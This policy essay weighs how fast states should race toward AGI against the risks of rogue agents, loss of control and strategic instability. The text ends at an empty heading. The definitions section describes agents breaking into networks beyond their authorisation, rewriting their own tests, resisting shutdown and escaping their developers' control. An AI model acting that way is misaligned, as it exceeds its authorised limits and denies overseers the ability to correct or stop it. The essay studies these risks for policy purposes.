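# Racing for strategic advantage in AI and managing the risks of rogue agents and instability

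## The choice between speed and caution

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work humans do, at human level or above. Companies in the United States, China and elsewhere are trying to build it, and governments increasingly treat it as a matter of national power. A government can push development along as fast as possible, hold it back until people know better how to control the systems, or choose a pace in between. Pushing may bring military and economic strength, but it can also make serious accidents more likely and frighten rivals into acting. Holding back reduces some of those dangers but may leave the lead to a country or company that takes less care.

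Here, racing means speeding up AI development to be first while giving risk reduction a lower priority. A state can therefore move fast without racing if it also funds safety work and waits for the results. A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's current capability.

### The terms

There is no agreed test for AGI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its charter as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable tasks, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues that deregulating AI would worsen its dangers to national security. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American policy research organisation, use a looser definition, human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks, and allow that the threshold may be unknowable. A program that beats every human at chess meets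 neither definition, but a system that could write software, plan a supply route, draft a contract and design an experiment, each as well as a competent professional, would come close to meeting both. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every cognitive field. Because the definitions of AGI are vague, a government may have to act before anyone agrees that a company has built it.

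An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, over many steps, with limited human direction. A system that opens a faulty program's code, edits it, runs the tests and puts the new version into service is an agent, while a chatbot that explains how to fix the program is barely one. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in March 2025, Dan Tadross of Scale AI, a company that prepares data and AI systems for the Pentagon, described military agents that would do much of the low-level work of a command staff while officers supervise the process (*Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities*, 2025).

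A rogue agent acts outside what its developers or operators authorised, whatever the cause. If an operator tells an agent to look for weaknesses in one company's network, and the agent finds a connection to a second company and breaks in there too, it has gone rogue even if the only fault was a badly worded instruction. Misalignment, a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers intended, is one of several possible causes. Developers who reward an agent for code that passes its tests might end up with one that rewrites the tests.

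Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system, is worse. The usual argument for why it could happen is that a system cannot finish its task if people switch it off, so almost any objective gives a capable enough system some reason to stay on. It is not yet known whether real systems will behave like this at a dangerous scale, though developers disclosed break-outs by their own agents in 2026.

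Strategic stability is a condition in which no major power has a strong incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. Nuclear powers have it when enough of each side's weapons would survive an attack to hit back, since an attacker then gains nothing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how AI could undo this. If one side could find the other's hidden weapons, or disable its command systems with fast autonomous weapons, a disarming first strike would start to look feasible, and every nuclear power would have to assume its own arsenal was at risk.

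A preventive attack is a state's use of force or sabotage to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, such as a cyberattack on a data centre before it finishes training a new model. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. For example, a country might build an AI system to find holes in its own networks. The same system can find holes in its neighbour's networks, and the neighbour cannot tell which use the country intends, so it builds one too, even though neither government wants a fight.

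### Five national security problems

In February 2025 Mitre and Predd published a RAND paper that sorted the dangers of AGI into five problems, and the following month Mitre presented the list at the Senate hearing. Mitre (2025) began *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* with a thought experiment about what the US government would do if an AI company announced that its next model could, at the touch of a button, do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the best one percent of humans.

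Such a workforce might produce what Mitre calls a wonder weapon. His hypothetical example is a cyber capability so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses that one strike would disable the enemy's means of striking back. A state that had it even briefly would gain a first-mover advantage, the extra benefit of reaching a capability before a rival does. SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), which summarizes a talk Mitre gave that June, adds the example of a tool that could accurately predict how complex scenarios turn out, and notes that nothing of either kind existed.

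The million programmers might matter more through many ordinary uses. Mitre calls this a systemic shift. The state that benefits gains a systemic advantage, which is a broad gain in national power from using AI across the armed forces, the economy and government rather than from one decisive weapon. He expects such a shift to change some old military balances. If AI makes sense of sensor data fast enough, forces that rely on hiding lose ground to those that are good at finding them. The balance could also change between large numbers of cheap weapons and a few precise ones, and between central and local command. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from inside OpenAI, covers similar ground under three headings: deterrence and the projection of force, the resources behind national power, and the ability of states to understand a changing situation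 and adapt to it.

The first two problems have conflicting implications for how much timing matters. If AI produces a wonder weapon, the date it arrives matters more than almost anything else. For a systemic shift, Mitre reads the history of military innovation as showing that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. A government that accepts this reading should worry less about a few months' lead and more about whether its own forces can use what companies have already built.

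Mitre's next concern is that AGI could act as a "malicious mentor" and explain to a non-expert, step by step, how to make dangerous malware or a weapon of mass destruction. He acknowledges that knowing how to build such a weapon is far from building it, but he points out that advances in related fields are lowering the practical barriers and that agents may carry out some of the steps themselves.

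The next possibility is that the AI becomes an actor in its own right, which he classes under artificial entities with agency. In the thought experiment, some of the million AI programmers escape the environment their developers built and operate across the internet, beyond human control and possibly misaligned. This is the most extreme form of the rogue agent problem.

The last problem is instability, in which competition between nations and companies to reach AGI raises tension and brings on the conflict that superiority was supposed to deter. Mitre stresses that a rival's decision to act will depend on what it believes about the front-runner's capabilities and intentions, so a false belief that a wonder weapon is close could be as dangerous as a true one.

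Mitre's testimony consists of his own opinions, with nearly every claim qualified by "might" or "could", and he neither ranks the five nor gives them probabilities, so none of this is evidence that any of them will happen. He offered the list as a rubric for checking a defence strategy, and it is good for that. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists three threats: rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems. The main advantage of Mitre and Predd's longer list is its separate entry for instability, under which the contest itself is a danger, whoever wins it.

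### How progress on one problem can set back another

According to SMA's summary of the June talk, Mitre stressed that the five problems are interdependent and that reducing one risk can make another worse. A government therefore may not be able to work through them one by one. The example of the million programmers illustrates how the risks interact.

Suppose the government leading in AI uses its AI systems to seek a military advantage. They search a rival's networks, design new weapons and speed up logistics. The rival sees some of this and guesses at the rest. It now has a reason to steal the model, sabotage the data centres, or build up its own forces before the gap widens. Pursuing systemic advantage can therefore provoke rivals even if the front-runner doesn't plan to attack anyone.

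RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a crisis exercise in which participants' views on first-mover advantage in AGI affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI development but could undermine stability between the United States and China. Participants who gave more weight to falling behind China than to threats to humanity tended to recommend action against China's progress. The exercise cannot show how a real crisis would go, but it does show that informed people can reach different conclusions from the same facts because they already disagree about how much being first is worth.

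Racing can lead a company to cut short the work that keeps its agents under control, especially when the race is close. Suppose, hypothetically, that the front-runner has a nine-month lead and needs four months to check thoroughly whether its new agents stay within their authorised limits. If it runs the check before going further and its rival keeps working, five months of lead remain. If it skips the check, it keeps all nine months but puts to work a million agents whose behaviour nobody has properly examined. If the lead were only three months, the check would take longer than the entire lead, and the pressure to skip it would be much greater, although the agents would be no safer. More money for testing helps only in part, because some of the work can't be sped up by spending more.

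*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a related trade-off, between security measures and productivity, as a "wicked problem", meaning that its requirements are open-ended and attempted solutions often have unintended consequences. A company can patch a known hole in its computer systems, but it has no such definite fix when deciding how much to slow down all its researchers to keep out spies.

Caution also has drawbacks. The million programmers could also repair weaknesses in hospitals, power grids and military networks, and each month of delay leaves those weaknesses open. If the rival does not pause, the delay also gives up some of the advantage. Senator Mike Rounds, who chaired the Senate hearing, assumed as much when he told the witnesses that the United States could not slow down because competitors would then outpace it. Tadross called the race neck and neck, with China ahead on data,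 the two countries level on algorithms and the United States ahead on computing power. He made this assessment in March 2025, and his company wanted the Pentagon to buy more AI and spend more on data, so it deserves some skepticism. But the worry holds whenever a rival is close enough to catch up and willing to keep going, even if his assessment was wrong. RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) explains that when both sides reason like this, the race can become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each may choose speed for fear of what the other will do.

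These three tensions (advantage against stability, speed against control, and caution against advantage) affect every later decision, but there are others. A state has to spread AI widely to gain a systemic advantage, and Mitre told the senators that greater dependence on the technology can create new vulnerabilities. Wide access also gives more people the chance to misuse a model, so a government that restricts access to keep weapons knowledge from non-experts may slow its own adoption.

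Gains in safety do not always reduce a country's power, though, and may even add to it. RAND has also published an argument that describes AI competition as a pentathlon, in which one of the five races is to manage large-scale AI risk. On this view, if damaging AI incidents become common, a country that can absorb and contain them has an advantage over one that cannot. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people need institutions in which they can live alongside AI and keep meaningful agency, and that they can build these only if competing powers are stable enough to leave them room. On either account, early safety work may sacrifice little power or even add to it, with the hard trade-off beginning only later. Finding where it begins requires evidence that the five problems alone do not provide.

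### Who decides

Mitre reminded the senators that the private sector, not the government, develops this technology, so "a state races" is shorthand. Companies decide when to train a model, how long to test it, how many people to assign to controlling it and when to release it. They also race one another, so a company may hurry for commercial reasons when its government would prefer it to wait.

Governments influence those choices by funding research, buying products, restricting exports and writing rules. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American policy promoted American companies' efforts to reach AGI and, from October 2022, used sweeping export controls to slow China down. Purchasing is a less visible form of influence. The company witnesses at the hearing wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI faster and buy it more easily, which would reward firms with products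 ready to sell.

The senators disagreed about limits. Rounds wanted to know how the country could keep its pace without losing sight of the dangers. His Democratic colleague Jacky Rosen wanted both guardrails and benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) and noted the administration's concern that guardrails might inhibit innovation. Mitre, a witness who firmly wanted America at the forefront, supported tests for dangerous abilities, such as offensive hacking or help with a bioweapon, but left the question of regulation to the government. He said officials should learn the current state of the technology, experiment with it to find national security uses, and plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or China unexpectedly getting ahead.

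The first of those jobs is harder than it sounds. Rounds asked whether industry and the Department of Defense had a regular forum for exchanging questions and ideas, and Mitre answered that such contact happened case by case. The companies therefore hold much of the information a government would need for its decision, and they have a commercial stake in the outcome. Some preparation can go ahead regardless. In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting where two members of Congress and outside experts discussed "no-regrets" actions against misuse, proliferation and loss of control, as well as warning signs that more general and autonomous systems were arriving.

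A government also has to decide how fast to move, and it helps to ask first how much a lead is worth. If a lead is worth little, the government loses little by being cautious, and many of the remaining questions become easier. If a lead is worth a great deal, rivals know that too, and their reactions matter more.

1. What is a lead in AI worth, and how long does the benefit last?
2. What does caution cost, in lost ground and in defences that arrive late?
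3. How much does speed raise the risk of rogue agents, and do actual incidents and the companies' own decisions support the estimate?
4. How will rivals react to a state that pulls ahead, or to one that slows down?
5. What do these estimates imply when a government puts them together, and how far does the result change if one of them is wrong?
6. Which national strategy follows, and does it survive a simulated crisis?
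7. When may armed forces hand tasks to AI agents?
8. Which limits could rivals agree on, and how would each check that the other was keeping to them?

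## Working out what a lead in AI is worth

The value of a lead in AI depends on what the leading state can do with its more capable systems, how long that takes, and how long its rival stays behind. If the leader is seven months ahead and needs two months to turn a new capability into a lasting advantage, the lead could matter a great deal. If it needs three years, the rival will have the same capability long before the leader gains that advantage.

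A lead in AI could benefit a country through a single decisive capability, broad adoption across the armed forces and the economy, or AI that speeds up further AI research. These depend on different facts, so a government needs a separate estimate for each.

### A single decisive capability

Mitre calls the attack in his wonder weapon example a "splendid first cyber strike". The phrase comes from nuclear strategy, where a splendid first strike destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them.

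In a cyber version, the AI would have to find unknown flaws in the rival's military networks. The attacker would have to use them to get in unnoticed, keep that access until the day of the strike, and then disable every means of hitting back at about the same time. It would also have to gain something permanent before the rival's engineers restored their systems. Better AI helps much more with finding the flaws than with the other steps.

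Joint tests from July 2026 by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies give some idea of how well AI could break into computer systems (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test used a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The most capable American models completed 28.5 steps on average, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed 17. The testers also gave the models 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The top models managed to run code of their choice on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

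So there was a real gap in a skill that matters for a cyber strike. But a nuclear command system would be a far harder target than the simulated network, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route through that its designers had included.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

If the rival has nuclear weapons, a decisive strike has to stop those too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence could make this possible. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage the weapons, and improved missile defences would intercept any remaining missiles.

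The political scientist James Fearon argues the opposite in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He reasons that a state could escape retaliation only with a first strike that removes all the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. He then lists ways the rival could respond, many of which don't require it to have AGI. If AI can break into command networks, the rival can isolate them more rigorously from outside networks and use codes printed on paper. If AI can find submarines in the ocean, the rival can move them to a large lake such as Baikal, out of reach of anti-submarine forces. It can use decoys to make mobile launchers much harder to find. Against better missile defences, it can use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's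 country in advance.

He also points out that a disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. Suppose 1,000 steps all have to work, and each works 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. The whole plan then succeeds only about 37% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time, which still leaves roughly a one in ten chance that a nuclear weapon survives. An attacker would not know the real figures, because it could not test the complete plan.

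The disagreement is largely about time. Fearon's countermeasures are plausible, but moving submarines or rebuilding a command network could take years, and Aschenbrenner expects AI to go from roughly human level to far beyond it in about a year. Fearon accepts, in discussing conventional missile forces, that time lags could matter. But he thinks a planned nuclear attack during such a lag is unlikely, because leaders would rarely see enough benefit to justify the risk. He worries more about each side fearing the other's first strike during a crisis.

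He also admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort the people who run the weapons. His conclusion is firmer than his argument supports. In the body of the chapter he calls a disarming strike "not likely", but by the end he claims that AGI "will not" undo the nuclear revolution. His case is still stronger than Aschenbrenner's, because it requires only that some of the rival's weapons survive, while Aschenbrenner's requires nearly everything to work the first time.

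If Fearon is right, a lead in AI is of limited use for conquering or coercing another nuclear power. He compares war between such powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear use, so the side that cares more can hold out against a stronger opponent. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion.

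A lead could still help in a war with a state that has no nuclear weapons, or in a fight between nuclear powers over territory that neither considers vital. Fearon gives the example of Chinese forces using better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also allows that a state could greatly strengthen its conventional operations, at least in the short run, if it alone could remove enemy cyber intrusions while disabling enemy military networks. He guesses that AI will favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground under more accurate fire.

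### Adoption or invention

Broad adoption takes longer to bring benefits. After a company builds a capable model, ministries, armed forces and firms have to get access to it, learn where it helps and reorganise their work around it. Output then rises, and the state converts some of the gain into military or diplomatic strength. A lead in building models is worth little if a rival completes the later steps sooner.

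Mitre's claim that adoption usually matters more than being first comes from Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Horowitz argues that whether a state benefits from a military innovation depends on how much the innovation costs and how much the armed forces have to reorganise to use it. Britain's navy pioneered the aircraft carrier, for example, but the American and Japanese navies used it more effectively. Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, change the balance of power slowly as they spread across industries, and that countries that train many ordinary engineers gain the most.

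On this view the United States could have the best models and still waste its lead. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reported in 2026 that armed forces need years to absorb AI, which makes a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" for them. A country's armed forces also cannot always use the models that give it a lead. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives access to its models only through the cloud, so the armed forces cannot build them into weapons or equipment that has to work after an enemy cuts the connection. When Anthropic refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In the civilian economy, according to the same article, Stanford's AI Index ranks the United States 24th in the world for adoption, at 28%, against 61% in Singapore.

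Several of the experts it quotes work for cybersecurity companies. It gives no data to support the claim that absorption takes years, though the claim would fit Horowitz's history.

Aschenbrenner would reply that AGI is easier to adopt than earlier technologies. Owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors, but an AI system that works like a remote employee could join an existing team, read the manuals and start work. Fearon doubts that this removes the delay. An AI might design an excellent drone swarm, but people would still have to build factories, change production, train units and make thousands of decisions on which their interests conflict. If AI takes over most of that work, a short lead becomes more valuable. Until there is evidence that it does, Horowitz and Ding have the stronger argument.

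### A lead that feeds itself

The strongest reason to value even a short lead is that AI might speed up AI research. Aschenbrenner expects that once AI systems can do an AI researcher's job, a company could run millions of copies and fit a decade's progress in algorithms into a year or less. A front-runner a few months ahead would then move far beyond its rival. *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), attributes the race for AGI to concern that whoever builds it first "could gain a strategic and permanent advantage". It also stresses that no one knows whether AGI is possible.

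The work that AI cannot speed up limits how much faster research can go. Suppose AI makes four-fifths of a project ten times faster but cannot speed up the rest, such as waiting for large experiments to finish. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 28, with 8 days for the faster work and 20 for the rest. That is about 3.6 times faster overall. The speed-up could never exceed five times, because the project would still take at least 20 days.

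Faster research also does not automatically make a lead last longer. Suppose a rival is six months behind, and each side's research speed doubles once its AI reaches a certain level. When the rival reaches that level, the front-runner has spent six months at double speed and is a year of ordinary progress ahead. But the rival now moves at double speed too, so it covers that distance in six months. The gap in capability has doubled, but the lead is still six months. The lead would become permanent only if the front-runner used those six months to stop the rival from following, or if the rival lacked an essential input such as advanced chips.

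AI has already helped to improve AI on a small scale. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests code, had found a faster way to run part of the training of the company's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1%.

Larger claims are harder to check, partly because people judge their own speed badly. In a randomised trial published in July 2025 by the research organisation METR, experienced software developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown may not apply to current ones. But the developers' misjudgement is still a good reason to want more evidence than a company's own account of how much AI helps it.

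Overall progress has not clearly sped up since late 2024. The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score then rose in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The new method therefore raised the pace, but the pace then held steady, whereas strong feedback should make it keep increasing.

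This is weak evidence against feedback. A point on the index does not correspond to a fixed amount of research, so capability in a more practical sense could be growing faster than the line suggests. Problems may also be getting harder just as AI gives researchers more help, and a model's score reflects research done months before its release. It is still unclear whether AI research will speed itself up enough to make a short lead decisive.

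### Measuring the lead

Several organisations estimate the current gap in months. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and anyone can download and run it. The gap between American and Chinese models therefore overlaps a good deal with the gap between closed and open-weight models. Epoch AI measures both gaps with its general index, and CAISI has used its own benchmarks to test a leading Chinese model. For cyber skills alone, the newsletter *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes results from UK AISI. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) places the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on a cyber version of Epoch's index.

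| Measured by | Comparison | Gap | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, general ability, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Unreleased models |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Closed Chinese models |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, general ability, April 2026 | About 8 months | All other Chinese models |
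| UK AISI, in Clark | Open-weight and closed models, 70 narrow cyber tests, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 through most of 2025) | Long attacks, where the gap is a little larger |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber, after August 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Everything except cyber |

Part of the spread comes from how people define a gap. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post by the commentator scaling01, explains that the trailing model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leading one. An analyst can match it to the leading model just above or just below it, which overestimates the gap in one case and underestimates it in the other, or can fit smooth trends to both groups and compare those. Epoch's figures show how much the choice can matter. Its average gap between open and closed models in 2026 was 8 points, which would be about seven months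 at 14 points a year, but Epoch's count gives four months.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which can mislead. Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford's finding that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence found that the difference on the LiveBench benchmark fell from 15% early in 2026 to 3% (83.4 against 81.1) after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Yet models with similar averages can differ greatly on the hardest tasks. In the Chrome test, the difference was 20 successes against none. A military rival may care mostly about the hardest tasks.

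The date of the comparison also matters. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one intelligence index shortly after its release in July, but had fallen to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* put the best American model at 65 points and the best Chinese one at 47 on the index from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models, so the new scores are not directly comparable with older ones.

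A reasonable planning estimate for publicly released models in 2026 is an American lead over China of about four to eight months. Tom's Hardware wrote that the lead could grow to nine months as the United States tightened its rules on chips and American companies made their models harder to copy. No outsider can measure the gap between unreleased systems. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China has models it does not make public, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than it looks.

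### What shortens or lengthens it

Imitation can shorten a lead quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and by January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 had matched the smaller of them, o1-mini, on Epoch's index. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. According to The Korea Times, three American agencies, including the FBI, said on 8 September 2026 that Chinese developers had used distillation aggressively to extract capabilities from American models. Several leading Chinese companies deny relying on it. A developer can make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning or blocking suspicious users. Keeping the model in-house can prevent distillation almost entirely, but it also prevents the rest of the country from adopting the model.

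A rival could catch up even faster by stealing a model's weights. The theft would nearly eliminate the lead in that model, though the thief would still need chips to run it and might not know how to build the next one. A government that funds a faster race but neglects security may therefore be funding its rival's progress too.

Chips may do more than anything else to preserve the American lead. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, examines the advantages that people often attribute to China. Qian finds no general return of talent to China. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's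 next AI chip at 2 petaflops, a measure of computing speed, and Nvidia's Rubin chip at 50 for running models. Bloomberg Intelligence's analyst is less sure that weaker chips will hold China back, since Chinese developers are learning to get more out of domestic ones.

Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies she looked at implied that larger was always better. A more useful approach is to name a particular benefit and check whether the lead would last long enough to secure it. The more of these questions a government can answer yes to, the more durable its lead:

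- Can it finish what it wants to do before the rival catches up? With a lead of four to eight months, it might find and repair flaws in critical software in time, but it could hardly reorganise an army.
- Would the benefit remain after the rival had equally good AI? Repaired software and trained staff would still be useful. A secret stock of flaws in the rival's networks loses its value as the rival finds and fixes them.
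- Does the rival lack something it cannot buy, build or do without for several years, such as advanced chips?
- Are the weights secure against theft, and can the developer limit distillation without keeping the model from its own country's users?
- Would the rival struggle to blunt the advantage by cheaper means, such as decoys or networks with no outside connection?
- Can the armed forces and ministries actually use the model, with the contracts, secure systems and trained people that this requires?
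- If the case for the lead depends on AI speeding up research, does independent measurement show the pace still rising, and could the front-runner use the extra capability before the rival's research speeds up too?

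## Counting what too much caution costs

Caution does harm only when it delays something useful or lets someone else get it first. Two safety rules that each take two months can therefore do very different amounts of harm.

Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months, and the government then requires two months of testing. If the company can build the next model during the tests, the testing adds a check and users get each model two months late, but the company still completes four models in two years. If it has to stop work until the tests are over, it completes only three in that time, and the delay grows by two months with every model. Most arguments against caution are about this second case, in which testing halts development.

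### The argument for speed

The Trump administration has argued against slowing down since its first weeks. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. He wanted to win by building power plants and chip factories. According to The Hill's *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit* (2025), he also warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reported that he credited the American lead to an open regulatory environment that had encouraged companies to experiment and invest. He expected over half of the estimated $700 billion of AI spending in 2028 to go to the United States, but that forecast doesn't show that light regulation attracts the money.

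In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on companies and governments to slow the pace at which AI improves. President Trump responded the next day, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but a day later he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 29 September he promised to "never stifle the growth" of a technology "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Says Top Tech Firms Have Signed Accord to 'Self-Police' AI Development* (2026).

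Trump's allies gave further reasons for his position. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, the country would lose the race to China. David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*). The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Sacks also suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would protect established companies from newer rivals.

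The administration's actions have been more mixed than its speeches. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes how the hacking ability of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, led the White House to set up what amounts to an approval system for the most advanced models. In November, after meeting President Xi Jinping, Trump said they had agreed to "some joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). News reports differ on what he had said at a summit in Shenzhen the day before. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that he opposed "robust" regulation, while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports the word as "globalist". The second version would leave more room for domestic rules.

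The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a Harvard student debate on whether the administration's strategy is sufficient to protect national security. The team in favour developed this case further, arguing that the greatest danger is falling behind technologically and that first-mover advantage is the best deterrent. It said the country could not wait for ideal legislation, because an imperfect strategy now is better than a perfect one later, and that export controls and independent supply chains would protect the country in the meantime.

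The opposing team replied that speed alone does not produce security, because the state also needs legal authority, supply chains and clear requirements. Energy and computing power may not grow fast enough to sustain the pace. Faster progress would also spread the practical knowledge behind cyberattacks and biological weapons, perhaps faster than institutions can respond.

Both teams accepted that rapid development is crucial, but they disagreed on whether the strategy is sufficient. The organisers had assigned the sides, so the debate is weak evidence of what informed people believe. It does show that the argument for speed relies on the country being able to correct a flawed strategy later, which is plausible if the flaw is a badly designed subsidy but much less plausible if an agent has already escaped.

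### Losing ground to a rival

Amodei accepts part of the argument about China. In a passage from his essay that Qian quotes, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, since beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. He treats any slowdown as shortening the lead by the same amount.

The subtraction leaves out how much Chinese developers depend on American progress. If American labs slow down, Chinese labs have less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Besides distillation, they can use techniques that American companies have already proven, and buy the same training data a few months later for much less. The article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as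 much computing power as the Chinese ones. That advantage alone should put the American labs about 13 months ahead, but distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how much lead American labs would lose if their computing power were limited. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so if every doubling counts equally, each is worth a little over three months. Halving the labs' computing power would eventually take about three months off their lead. Cutting it to a quarter would take off 6.5 months, which is all the lead they now have after distillation. The evidence on distillation is scarce, so the actual losses could be quite different, but a moderate limit looks acceptable and a severe one does not.

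If American labs instead hold back each finished model for an extra six months, Chinese labs lose about six months of newer models to learn from, so ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold or even widen. The visible gap could still shrink. If a Chinese lab stays seven months behind the best American system, but the public can use only American models that are six months old, the gap on the market is one month, and people could easily think that caution had lost the lead.

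Parrack (2026) is more optimistic in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* In his version of pacing, companies research new models at less than maximum speed but continue to deploy existing ones. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI. On those numbers, the American lab could use about 29% of its computing power to keep pace with the Chinese lab and the rest for safety, security or customers.

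Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety, and he says his argument could fail if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls stopped working. A slowdown therefore does the most harm when it is long and the rival has plenty of chips and no longer needs to copy. A short slowdown does much less harm if the rival has few chips and still learns from the leader's releases.

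Governments can also overestimate a rival. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, which summarises a *Foreign Policy* article, reports that in the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly expected the Soviet Union to have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy.

### Defenders who have to wait

Attackers need only one open flaw in a piece of software. Defenders have to find the flaws, write repairs and get everyone who runs the software to install them, so a few months with a better tool can matter more to defenders than to attackers. In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Mahmood (2026) warns that this lead is short because open-weight models catch up with the frontier in three months on average.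 After that, neither the developer nor the government can limit who uses the capability.

Suppose attackers will get an equivalent model in three months and defenders need two months to fix the flaws in their systems. If defenders get the model immediately, they finish with a month to spare. If a two-month review keeps it from everyone, defenders have only one month left, and about half the flaws will still be open when attackers get their model. If the review keeps the model from the public but lets trusted defenders use it from the first day, they lose almost none of that time. The worst policy for defenders is a general hold that gives a hospital's security team no earlier access than any other customer.

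In June 2026 Jie Tang, a founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, said that China would have a model as capable as Mythos before the end of the year. If he is even roughly right, American defenders have only months to use such a model before a foreign developer can decide who else gets one.

Early access helps defenders less where attack is much easier than defence. Mahmood expects defending against a virus designed in a laboratory to cost far more than making one. A few months' head start would not close that gap, so delaying the capability could leave defenders better off.

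### Growth and medicine

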